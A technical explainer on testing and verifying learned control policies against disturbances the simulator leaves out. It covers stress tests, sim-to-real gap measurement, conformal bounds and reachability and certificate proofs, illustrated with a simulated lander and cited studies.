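Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, tested learned policies on a simulated cart-pole. The policies were trained without noise or injected forces, although two of the training methods included an opponent that pushed against the policy. Glossop then disturbed the pole, the motor commands or the sensor readings with random noise, lasting steps, short impulses and repeating waves, and increased the disturbance until the policies lost control. Performance fell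 gradually as random noise on the pole grew, but it often collapsed suddenly with a lasting step, so testing with random noise alone would have made all the policies look much more robust. The most robust policy coped with a steady extra force of up to about 5 newtons on the cart.

Her study also shows that a poorly chosen metric can hide a failure. The metric averaged performance over each run, and a run ended when the policy lost control, so one policy appeared to do better than the others under large steps because it failed sooner. Checking each run against a pass-or-fail requirement avoids this error.

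Engineers can use the same design to compare remedies. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) left a trained policy unchanged, introduced faults of several kinds and sizes in simulated walking and running robots, and measured how much an added correction system helped.

These margins don't give a probability of failure, because nobody knows how large or how common the unknown disturbances are. They still help in choosing between two controllers that have failed equally rarely in testing. A wide margin against several unrelated disturbances is also some reason to hope the controller will cope with some of the 5% of runs for which the simulator gives no information.

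### A statistical guarantee before the first flight

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) made the zero-failure test part of training. They began with a small region of starting states that a classical controller provably handles in a simplified model. They trained a neural policy on a sample of those states, then tested it on fresh random ones. If it failed, they added the failure to the training set, retrained the policy and restarted the test from zero. When the policy passed, they enlarged the region in one direction and repeated the process until they could enlarge it no further.

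A pass meant 99% confidence that the policy would break its limits, or fall short of a promised level of performance, in at most 1% of runs. By the zero-failure formula, this takes 459 runs without a failure. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the initial ones for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor drone. Growth per dimension was similar, averaging a factor of about 1.6 for both, because the drone's state has twelve dimensions and the cart-pole's has four.

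Four policies trained by conventional reinforcement learning broke their limits in 7% to 20% of runs in the enlarged cart-pole region, and in 15% to 54% of runs in the drone's. However, training the drone policy with the new method took 14 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, compared with about 10 hours on a single core for the conventional methods. Part of the new method's advantage may therefore come from the extra computing.

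The trials on real hardware are more relevant to unmodelled disturbances. Curcio and colleagues blew air at both machines with a powerful fan, a disturbance absent from training. They tested two versions of their policy, one trained with small random errors in its readings and commands and one trained without them. Both had passed the same statistical test with no failures. With the fan on and the cart starting 28 cm from its target, the version trained with errors settled in 62 steps (just over a second) and the classical controller in 118. The version trained without errors took 1,000 steps, the full length of the run. On the drone, both neural policies completed the course in the wind, but the classical controller failed.

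Policies from the first stage of training had passed the statistical test on the small initial region. In later trials, however, one of the two cart-pole policies failed to stabilise the cart-pole, and neither drone policy completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator. A guaranteed failure rate of at most 1% in one simulator may therefore not hold in another. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is a sign of a policy fit for real use, which is plausible, though they compared only a few policies on two machines. The fan trials don't show how much more wind the final policies could withstand, because nobody increased it to the point of failure.

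### Failures that no controller could have avoided

When a controller fails a test, engineers need to know whether a better one would have passed. If so, they can retrain or replace the controller. If not, they need stronger thrusters, a different route or a narrower requirement.

Suppose the lander's thrusters can move it at most 1.1 m sideways each second. In a crosswind of 1.2 m per second, the policy lands 5.46 m off and fails. A rule that always thrusts at full power towards the target line would pass, because the error would grow by only 0.1 m per second, from 1 m to 2 m. The failure is therefore due to the policy. In a wind of more than 1.5 m per second, no controller could pass, even at full thrust. Only failures in winds between about 1.1 and 1.5 m per second can therefore be attributed to the policy.

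Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, turned this distinction into an automatic procedure. They call a state safe if some policy could avoid disaster from there, whatever chance events follow. A bug is a safe state from which the tested policy can still reach disaster. A fault is a decision that can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one.

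Their procedure has three steps:

1. A program simulates the policy and, wherever chance allows several outcomes, favours those closest to disaster. In the same number of simulated runs, this found many more failures than choosing outcomes evenly at random, though the most effective versions also needed by far the most computing time.
2. A test oracle, a program that judges test results, checks whether a state in the failed run was safe. It tries alternative actions, follows every possible outcome of each, and backtracks when one leads to disaster.
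3. The oracle works backwards through the run to find the decision after which safety was no longer certain.

For the lander in the crosswind, the fault is the sixth command after contact ends. Just before that command, the error is 4.36 m, and full thrust from then on would still keep the error at touchdown to 4.86 m. Just after it, the error is 4.69 m, and the smallest possible error at touchdown is 5.09 m. The lander could therefore no longer land within the limit four seconds before touchdown, although its error at that point was still inside it.

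Jain and colleagues tested small neural networks on puzzles, a truck with unreliable brakes, a cart-pole and similar tasks. The best oracle judged most states in a fraction of a second, and it found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, usually exactly one. Failures in the other 14% may also have been avoidable, since the search had limits on time and memory. Jain and colleagues also found that changing a single decision per run would not have been enough for a considerable share of the bugs. The method needs a model in which the program can list every action and outcome, which is realistic for a puzzle but much harder for a drone in turbulence.

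Where no such model exists, engineers can compare the policy with other controllers. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki of Princeton searched for conditions in which a learned controller does badly but better performance is possible. They measured regret, which is the best achievable performance in a scenario minus the controller's own. The search ignores scenarios in which no controller could do well, because their regret is low. A reinforcement learning agent chose the conditions. For the best achievable performance, they mostly used the best result from several established hand-written controllers, each run separately under identical conditions.

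They tested three programs that manage internet traffic. The search found scenarios in which these programs performed 43% to 64% worse than the reference. One of them, Park, assigns jobs to fast and slow servers. In these scenarios, it sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% under normal conditions, even though at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. Park was clearly at fault, because a simple rule sent most of the same jobs to fast servers.

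If a reference controller succeeds, the failure was avoidable, provided that the reference had no information the policy lacked, such as advance knowledge of the wind. Even if every reference fails, a better controller might still have succeeded. Hè and colleagues prove that the regret they find falls short of the true worst case by at most the sum of the search's error and the reference's error. Neither error is easy to measure, so the regret they find is best treated as a lower bound on the worst case.

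Whether a collision counts as unavoidable also depends on which moment in the run engineers examine. Warner and colleagues divided the truck's nine collisions under diffusion-based sampling into five planner failures and four unavoidable ones, in which the truck would have had to brake harder than its brakes allow. But on average the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The truck might have avoided some of the four by slowing down earlier, and working backwards through the run would show whether it could have.

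Whether a failure was avoidable also depends on the requirement. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a policy that docked in 78.7% of simulated attempts, while a classical controller docked in all of them. But the classical controller broke operating limits, such as those on closing speed, in 33.1% of its steps, and its overall rate of violations was three times the policy's. Its success therefore does not prove that a controller could have docked every time within the limits.

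Retraining a controller on the faults found can cause new ones. Hè and colleagues fine-tuned Sage, a program that sets sending rates, on scenarios from several search methods. Its shortfall, on a normalised scale, fell from 0.288 to 0.141 in the worst scenarios but rose from 0.009 to 0.136 under normal conditions. Retraining effectively produces a new controller, so engineers need to repeat the random runs and the margin tests before relying on it.

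## Measuring how far the simulator departs from the real vehicle

Engineers need real hardware to check the assumption that 5% of the lander's real runs encounter a disturbance the simulator leaves out, but hardware is slow to test and can break. They replace the simulated parts of the control loop with real ones a few at a time, so that missing disturbances show up while a failure would still do little damage.

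### From the simulator to full operation

Engineers can first run the policy in a second, more detailed simulator. The early drone policies of Curcio and colleagues failed at this stage. Next, in hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real flight computer, and sometimes real motors and sensors, to a simulator that still calculates how the vehicle moves. They then test the moving vehicle at low risk, on a tether, over a net or close to the ground, before allowing full operation.

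| Stage | What is real | Missing disturbances it can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second simulator | Nothing | Errors peculiar to the first simulator | Anything both simulators leave out |
| Hardware in the loop | Flight computer and its software, sometimes motors and sensors | Delays, firmware filters, autopilot settings | Forces on the vehicle |
| Tethered or low-risk trial | The whole vehicle | Weak thrust, vibration, bending frames, sagging batteries | High speeds, strong winds, anything the tether masks |
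| Full operation | Everything | Weather, terrain, wear, and combinations of these | Whatever has not happened yet |

Motors show why the intermediate stages are useful. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports that simulators often model a drone's motors as responding instantly, whereas motors measured on very small drones had a time constant of about 0.15 seconds, the time they take to complete roughly 63% of a change. According to *AirGym* (2025), a policy can learn to hover steadily in simulation by switching its thrust rapidly up and down, but real motors cannot follow those commands and the drone crashes. Testing with a real motor on a bench would reveal the problem without a crash.

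A controller that almost never fails in simulation can fail more often on the real vehicle. The drone policy in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) flew through a moving gap in 99.3% of 1,000 runs in its training simulator, but in only 8 of 10 real flights. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval for the real success rate is wide (about 44% to 97%), but a real rate as high as 99.3% is very unlikely.

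A larger gap also makes real testing longer. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a method that trains policies in simulation and promotes one only after it passes a statistical test. The method's bound on the data needed for this test rises with the gap. The experiments used simulated "production" environments, so the result still needs a trial on hardware.

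### Replaying real commands

A failed trial can show that the simulator differs from the real vehicle, but not where. To find out where, engineers record the states and commands of a real run and feed the commands to the simulator. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) does this one step at a time, resetting the simulator to each recorded state and applying the recorded command. The residual, which is the measured next state minus the simulated one, estimates the disturbance w for that step.

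In the crosswind, the lander's error grows from 1 m to 2.0 m in the first second. The simulator predicts an error of 0.8 m, so the residual is 1.2 m, more than twice the disturbance bound. The residual is the same at every later step.

The gap is quite different without the resets. If engineers start the simulator at 1 m and replay all ten recorded commands, the simulated lander ends up 12 m from the real one, because those commands counter a wind that the simulator lacks. If they let the policy respond to the simulated errors, the two landers end only 5.36 m apart. The same wind produces all three figures, so a reported gap means little unless the engineers say how they calculated it.

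Residuals can also miss a disturbance. Suppose the lander's position sensor always reads 1 m too high. The recorded state and next state are then both 1 m too high, so the residual is zero, but the lander settles 1 m from the target line. Only an independent measurement reveals this error. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), motion-capture cameras measured a drone's true position indoors. The largest difference from simulation was in how far the drone drifted, mainly because of its optical-flow sensor, which infers motion from images of the ground.

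Engineers may also attribute a residual to the wrong cause. A half-strength thruster leaves a residual of a tenth of the lander's current error, so at an error of 5 m it produces the same residual as a wind of 0.5 m per second. Data from several different errors would distinguish the two, because the wind's residual stays constant. *QuadVerse* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a four-legged robot by replaying about 10 minutes of recorded joint commands in simulation and training a correction that makes the simulated robot move like the real one. The replay uses a model of the real terrain, because on flat simulated ground the correction would compensate for the effects of bumps as if they were motor faults.

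Engineers then need to turn a finite set of residuals into a bound for later tests and proofs. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured a bound on the gap that holds with a stated minimum probability, added it to the simulator's model as uncertainty, and verified the controller on the resulting model. A bound measured in one environment may not hold in another, since the measured gap differed between environments in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022).

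A single bound on the gap must also cover the worst moment of a run, so it is larger than necessary the rest of the time. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) therefore lets the bound vary with the state and the command, though it compares a mathematical model with a detailed simulator rather than with a real vehicle. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to random disturbances and gives a confidence level for the bound. This bound applies to the average next state, so a single gust can still push the vehicle outside it. The risks of error also add up across the state variables. With a 1% risk for each of a drone's twelve variables, the guaranteed confidence in the whole bound is 88%.

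### A drone that turned to face its next waypoint

Step-by-step comparison is difficult when real and simulated flights do not line up in time or place. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, compared whole distributions of measurements instead. A conventional controller steered their eight-rotor drone between waypoints. A network trained by reinforcement learning adjusted the controller's horizontal speed commands by up to 1 metre per second, twice a second, to counter wind. Another network estimated the wind's force. Both networks learned entirely from simulated flights.

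The team made five real flights at Fort Devens, Massachusetts, four around an E-shaped course and one around a longer course with more complex turns. To estimate the wind, they let the drone hold its altitude without position commands and measured its drift. They then repeated the courses in the simulator with the estimated wind plus turbulence. Figures for the E-shaped course are averages over its four flights.

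| Course | Average deviation | Largest deviation | Time more than 2 m off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| E, simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| Long, real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |
| Long, simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |

On average, the real drone strayed about 2.4 times as far off course as the simulated one. (The paper's abstract gives the increase as around 100%, but these figures give about 140%.) No flight went more than 5 m off course, and Coursey and colleagues suggest that the transfer from simulation may be good enough where a 5 m corridor is available. But the long flight came within 2 cm of that limit in a wind of only about 4 m/s.

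To find the cause, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and simulated distributions of each measurement:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)) over all values x. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions that do not overlap.

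The simulated and real flights differed little in horizontal position and speed, and most in yaw, the direction the drone's nose points. The simulator held yaw fixed, but the real autopilot turned the drone to face each new waypoint. The estimated wind forces also diverged, probably because the network gave them relative to the drone's own axes, which turned with the real drone. After conversion to fixed axes, the estimates from simulation matched the wind, but those from the real flights were noisier and did not always match. Either the wind differed from the team's measurement, or the network failed at headings absent from its training data.

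Two further networks, trained only on simulated flights, showed where along the course the real flights differed from the simulated ones. An autoencoder compressed 12 measurements into 6 numbers and reconstructed the measurements from those numbers, and a transition model predicted the next state from the current state and the learned controller's command. Their errors on real data were largest when the drone flew south, with its nose pointing the opposite way from the simulation. The autoencoder's errors were much smaller without yaw and its rate of change.

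This evidence shows convincingly that the yaw differed, but not that the difference caused the larger deviations. Networks trained on a couple of simulated flights would probably make errors at an unfamiliar heading even if the simulator's physics were perfect, and the drone did not stray much further when flying south. The real drone also had different low-level control software from the simulated one. Coursey and colleagues recommend either fixing the yaw on the real drone or training the controller for changing yaw, and flights with either change would help to show whether yaw was the cause. They also conclude that the controller acted correctly because its corrections opposed the estimated wind, but that estimate may have been wrong.

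The missing disturbance was an autopilot setting, which a hardware-in-the-loop test would probably have exposed before any flight. Comparing distributions ignores the order of the measurements, so it can miss the difference between a steady wind and one that changes every second.

### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Research in 2025 and 2026 has gone beyond describing such gaps. Engineers can correct the simulator or bound its error, and they can now also use an imperfect simulator to get more information from each real run.

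*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines real and simulated runs using a statistical technique called control variates. Each real run is paired with a simulated run under the same conditions. Suppose 20 real test descents end 1.9 m from the target on average, their simulated counterparts end 1.5 m away, and thousands of simulated descents over the full range of conditions average 1.7 m. The 20 tests were evidently easier than usual, so the real average should be corrected upward. If the real error typically changes by 0.8 m for each metre of change in the simulated error, the corrected estimate is 1.9 + 0.8 × (1.7 − 1.5) = 2.06 m. A constant error in the simulator does not affect this estimate, because it cancels in the subtraction.

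With n paired runs, k extra simulated runs and a correlation of ρ between paired outcomes, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where F is the real outcome. If ρ is 0.8 and k is very large, the middle term is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The 20 real runs then give the precision of 20/0.36, or about 56. With only 40 extra simulated runs they would be worth about 35, because the simulated mean would itself be uncertain.

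The benefit shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. At a correlation of 0.5, the 20 runs give the precision of 27, and at 0.3 only 22. For cars at intersections, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle, and 138 real episodes gave the precision of 807. For a walking robot's speed errors, they found a correlation of 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%.

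The correlation between simulated and real results depends on the choice of tests as well as on the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picked up objects from four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59, and using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20%. Without the fourth position, which was hard both in simulation and in reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulated results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict differences among the easy ones.

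An unnoticed change in the correlation between simulated and real results does more harm than a weak correlation. Suppose engineers measure a correlation of 0.8 in calm weather and keep the same correction after the weather changes and the correlation drops to zero. The correction then only adds noise, so 20 real runs give the precision of about 12 uncorrected runs, while the engineers still assume the precision of 56. Recalculating the correlation from the new pairs guards against this, but 20 pairs give only a rough estimate. Badithela and colleagues warn that control variates can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow when real runs are few. Their own intervals are valid for any number of runs, but save fewer real runs.

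Pairing can also be impractical, for instance when the real data come from an older version of the policy. *X4Val* (2026) addresses this by training a model on unpaired data from several sources to predict real outcomes. All these methods estimate an average and assume that the real tests represent the conditions of use.

### Predicting the next run

Before a silent run, operators need to know how far the simulator may depart from the real vehicle on that flight, rather than on average. Conformal prediction bounds the error on the next run without assuming anything about the policy, the simulator or the shape of the error distribution.

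Suppose engineers have complete records of 19 descents and note the largest residual in each. They assume that these runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the 20 runs would not change their joint probability. Each run is then equally likely to have the largest residual of the 20, so the chance that the next run exceeds all 19 earlier ones is at most 1 in 20. With probability at least 95%, then, the next run's largest residual does not exceed the largest seen so far.

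The bound for n past runs and a permitted miss rate of α is the score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 19 runs and a miss rate of 5%, this is the 19th score, the largest. For 18 runs the rank is still 19, but there are only 18 scores, so 18 runs are too few for a 95% bound.

If the largest residual in the lander's 19 descents is 0.46 m, the next descent's residual will be no larger with probability at least 95%. If so, a descent that starts with an error of 1 m touches down at most 2.16 m from the target. The 95% is averaged over possible sets of past descents as well as over the next descent. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the 19 descents were mild enough for their bound to cover fewer than 90% of later ones.

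Engineers must count runs as samples rather than time steps. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) treats each complete run as a single sample. The 19 descents contain 190 one-second residuals, but the ten from each descent share the same weather, so they are not 190 independent samples. If crashes destroy some records, exchangeability also fails, because the 19 surviving records then come from milder descents than is typical.

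### When the next run is of a different kind

If the 20th descent meets the crosswind of 1.2 m per second, its largest residual will certainly exceed the earlier bound of 0.46 m. The bound then fails every time instead of one time in 20, and this failure can't be predicted from the 19 records.

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured such a failure in a vision network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation, rather than in a controller. They set the network's conformal bounds on computer-generated images so that the predicted range should contain the true value 90% of the time. On photographs of a laboratory mock-up, the range contained the true value for 80.4% of images under soft light and 66.0% under a harsh lamp. The network gave a range that looked valid but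 was wrong for 8.0% of images under soft light and 18.1% under the lamp. Bounds set for 95% still held, so a team that checked only that level would have missed the failure.

Chenni and colleagues recovered the promised 90% by altering the computer-generated images to look like the photographs before setting the bounds. This required photographs taken in the same conditions as the test images, though not the true positions, and no such samples exist for a disturbance that has never occurred.

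Other methods assume that the new distribution differs from the old one by at most a stated amount. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) shows how the number of runs needed grows with that amount. One way to measure the shift is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is at most ε, engineers can keep a 95% guarantee by requiring 95% plus ε on the old data. This takes 19 runs with no shift, 33 with a shift of 0.02, and 99 with a shift of 0.04. No number of runs is enough if the shift is 0.05 or more.

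That threshold is uncomfortably low. If 5% of the lander's real runs meet conditions unlike anything in the 19 descents, the shift ε can be as large as 0.05, and engineers can no longer obtain a 95% bound. They could accept a weaker guarantee, that the original bound holds with probability at least 95% minus ε.

Justifying ε is harder. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs of each distribution, which was possible because their "deployed" robot arm was also simulated. For a real vehicle, an estimate from past flights covers only the changes that occurred on those flights. Some newer methods avoid assuming a fixed ε by adjusting the bound as results arrive. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that these methods achieve the right coverage in the long run but do not guarantee it at each step. They are little help when the outcome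 of a run cannot be observed, because there are no results from which to adjust the bound.

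## Proving limits on the controller's behaviour

A bound estimated from past descents covers only similar runs. A proof instead starts from a set of possible states and a disturbance bound W, and shows that the closed loop meets its requirement under every disturbance within that bound, including sequences that no test has tried. If the assumptions hold during the run, the conclusion holds even if nobody observes the outcome.

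The lander's calculations have so far assumed that g(e) = 0.8e. With a real network in the loop, g is too complicated to write as a useful formula, but an inequality can replace it. Suppose analysis shows that |g(e)| is at most 0.8|e| for all errors up to 8 m. The loop then removes at least a fifth of the error each second in that range, which is enough to bound the error throughout the descent.

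### Bounding a network's outputs

A verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, computes limits on the output that hold for every input in a range. Testing a thousand errors between −8 and 8 m would not prove the inequality, because it could fail at an untested error between two of them.

In a typical control network, each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, most commonly the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to bound such a network, computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The true output always lies between the final two bounds, but they can be much too far apart because the method ignores that neurons share inputs. If one part of a network computes x and another computes −x, for x between 0 and 1, their sum is always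 0, but the method gives bounds of −1 and 1.

The leading verifiers avoid this by using linear bounds. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) briefly describes the method. The verifier bounds each neuron's output below by one straight line and above by another. It then combines these lines through the network to bound the final output between two linear functions of the input, so x and −x cancel in the example above.

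This method handles weighted sums without error, but its bounds become loose at ReLUs whose input sum could be positive or negative. If the sum can be anything from −2 to 6, the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU rises from 0 at one end to 6 at the other. When the sum is 0, the line allows an output as high as 1.5, although the true output is 0.

Verifiers tighten such bounds by branch and bound. They split a hard case in two, for instance by whether the neuron's sum is positive or negative, since the ReLU is a straight line in each half. They can also split the range of inputs. They bound each half and keep splitting until they have proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. A graphics processor can work on many cases at once, but each split neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons can produce about a billion.

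### Carrying the bounds forward in time

Limits on the commands, a model of the plant and the bound W together give a set that contains every possible next state. Repeating the calculation from that set gives a set for two steps ahead, and so on. The reachable set is the set of states that the closed loop can actually enter. Estornell and colleagues note that it normally cannot be computed exactly, so tools compute a larger set that encloses it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never enter that state.

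The excess tends to grow with each step. Suppose the lander's network commands a move of exactly −0.2e, the air is still, and the error e starts between 4 and 6 m. The commands then lie between −1.2 and −0.8 m. Adding the two ranges gives a next error between 2.8 and 5.2 m, but the true range is 3.2 to 4.8 m. The sum is too wide because it includes impossible cases, such as a lander at 6 m receiving the command meant for one at 4 m. The width of the calculated range therefore grows by a fifth each second, when it should shrink by a fifth. After ten seconds the calculated range is −5.7 to 6.7 m, and the proof fails, although every such descent ends between 0.43 and 0.64 m from the target.

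Linear bounds avoid this within one step, because they keep the relation between error and command. For several steps, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes two strategies. A tool can put a box around the possible states after each step and continue from the box, which is fast but discards every relation between variables and between time steps. It can instead express each later state in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances since, which is slower but gives tighter sets. The paper's program, CLIPPER, starts with boxes and switches to the second strategy at steps where the boxes are too large for a proof. It can also split the set of states partway through the run, which gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than using the same number of splits on the starting states alone.

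Boxes lose more precision when the set of states rotates. The smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If this happens at every step, the box after five steps has 32 times the original area, although rotation alone leaves the square's area unchanged. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) computed the set of states from which a simulated rover, controlled by a small neural network, might hit an obstacle. They used their own method and then NNV, an established tool that they set up to enclose the states in a box after each step. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large for a half-second run and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second run. Both sets were valid, but using NNV's would have meant ruling out many more starting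 positions.

### The lander's bounds

The lander has only one state variable, so its bounds need no software. If |g(e)| ≤ 0.8|e| and each push is at most W, then after one second

|next e| ≤ 0.8|e| + W

Applying this twice gives 0.64|e| + 0.8W + W. After ten seconds the bound is 0.8¹⁰|e| + (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹)W. The sum in brackets equals (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/(1 − 0.8), or 4.46, so

|e at touchdown| ≤ 0.107|e| + 4.46W

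where e is the error at last contact. Over a longer silence the first term shrinks towards zero and the sum rises towards 5, which gives a long-run bound of 5W.

The inequality for g holds only for errors up to 8 m, so the engineers must also check that the error never exceeds 8 m. An error of 8 m shrinks to at most 6.4 m before the next push, so the error stays within the limit if W is at most 1.6 m.

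Requiring the touchdown error to be at most 5 m then gives the largest error that operators can accept at last contact.

| Disturbance bound W | Worst touchdown error from 1 m | Largest acceptable error at last contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.34 m | Any in the verified region (up to 8 m) |
| 1.0 m | 4.57 m | 5.0 m |
| 1.1 m | 5.02 m | 0.84 m |
| 1.2 m | 5.46 m | None |

Raising W from 1.0 to 1.1 m adds 0.45 m to the worst touchdown error. Because the loop removes nearly 90% of the initial error by touchdown, the lander would have to start more than 4 m closer to offset this increase. With a reading of 1 m, the operators have a proof for W = 1.0 m but not for W = 1.1 m.

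A real verifier would have trouble proving the inequality close to the target, where 0.8|e| shrinks to zero and leaves no margin for loose bounds. Engineers can instead prove |g(e)| ≤ 0.8|e| + 0.01 m and add the extra centimetre to W, which increases the error bound at touchdown by less than 5 cm.

### Certificates

The ten-step bound requires the engineers to know how long the outcome will go unobserved. A certificate removes this requirement. It is a function of the state whose properties engineers can check for a single step, and those properties imply safety or stability for a run of any length. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the two main kinds, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions.

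A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and without disturbances it falls at every step. Under a steady disturbance V cannot keep falling to zero, so the condition becomes that, for every disturbance within the bound, V falls whenever it is above some level and stays at or below that level once it gets there. For the lander, V can be |e|. The next error is at most 0.8|e| + W, so the error is certain to fall when |e| is above 5W, which is also the long-run bound. Once |e| is at or below 5W, it stays there, because 0.8 × 5W + W = 5W.

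A barrier function B proves that the system never enters an unsafe state. With disturbances included, it must satisfy the following conditions:

- B is at least 0 at every permitted starting state.
- B is negative at every unsafe state.
- From any state where B is at least 0, no disturbance within the bound leads to a state where B is negative.

Henzinger and colleagues state the last condition for continuous time without disturbances. In their version, B may fall as the system nears the edge of the safe region but must stop falling at the edge. With disturbances, the condition must hold for the worst one allowed.

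For the lander, B = 5 − |e| satisfies the condition for any W up to 1.0 m, because an error of at most 5 m leads to a next error of at most 4 m + W. The system then cannot leave the set of states where B is at least 0, which is called an invariant set. The earlier rule that the operators should see an error of at most 5 m at last contact was a certificate of this kind. It allows slightly less wind than the ten-step bound does from a starting error of 1 m, but it remains valid if the silence lasts a minute instead of ten seconds.

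With a real vehicle, nobody knows in advance which function will work as a certificate, so a common approach is to train a second network to be one. A verifier checks the conditions, any counterexample goes into the training data, and training resumes until the check succeeds or time runs out. The check takes a lot of computation because it must cover the whole region of states. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. Henzinger and colleagues therefore propose checking the certificate while the system is running, only for states that the system is about to enter.

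Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, show how to build an invariant set from ordinary output bounds. They look for limits on the readings and the commands that meet two conditions. If the readings stay within their limit, the network's commands must stay within theirs. If the commands and disturbances stay within their limits, the next readings must too. Because a command affects only later readings, no reading can be the first to exceed its limit, so the argument is not circular.

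One example is a plant that keeps half of its state each second and adds the command and a disturbance of at most 0.5. If the network's command never exceeds 0.5 for readings up to 2, the next state is at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so a state that starts at or below 2 stays there. An older method uses only the network's gain, the largest ratio of command to reading. If the network gives a command of 0.4 at a reading of 0.5, its gain is at least 0.8. The older method must then allow for a command of 1.6 at a reading of 2, which the network never gives, so it cannot prove that the state stays at or below 2.

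Wang and colleagues report a result five times better than the gain method's on a simulated cart-pole. They also wrote a program that searched for damaging disturbances, and it found failures that exhaustive random simulation had missed.

### The largest disturbance a proof can cover

Suppose the engineers have their proof for W = 0.5 m, but after contact ends a steady wind pushes the lander 1.3 m per second. From an error of 1 m, the lander touches down 5.9 m from its target and fails. The proof is still correct, because it did not show that such a wind was impossible. The main objection to relying on proofs here is that a proof holds only under its assumptions, and an unmodelled disturbance is by definition outside them.

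Engineers can answer much of this by computing the largest W for which the proof still works and asking whether anything in the real environment could exceed it. For a starting error of 1 m, this limit is 1.09 m per second, the same as the margin found in testing. The proof does not depend on what causes a push, so it also covers disturbances nobody has thought of, as long as the combined push stays below 1.09 m per second.

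To make the comparison, engineers need to convert W to wind speed. If a wind of 10 metres per second produces the modelled push of 0.5 m, and the push grows with the square of the wind speed as air drag does, then 1.09 m corresponds to a wind of about 14.8 metres per second. A factor of more than two in W is a factor of only about 1.5 in wind speed. The proof is useful if the strongest gust on record at the site is 12 metres per second, but if that gust is 20, the engineers know before the flight that they have no proof for the windiest days.

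They can also raise the limit by shortening the time between the last reading and touchdown. If the reading of 1 m came five seconds before touchdown instead of ten, the largest W would be 1.38 m, and the proof would cover the wind of 1.3 m for which it failed above.

The guarantee is much weaker when a disturbance changes how the loop responds instead of adding a push. The proof still holds if the lander loses half its thrust. While the error is at most 5 m, the missing thrust is equivalent to a push of at most 0.5 m per second. A wind of 0.5 m brings the total to 1.0 m, which the barrier function covers. With no thrust, the missing part reaches 1.0 m and the total reaches 1.5 m, so the proof fails. The lander also failed in tests without thrust. Without thrust, nothing corrects the earlier pushes, so the error has no long-run bound, whatever the size of W.

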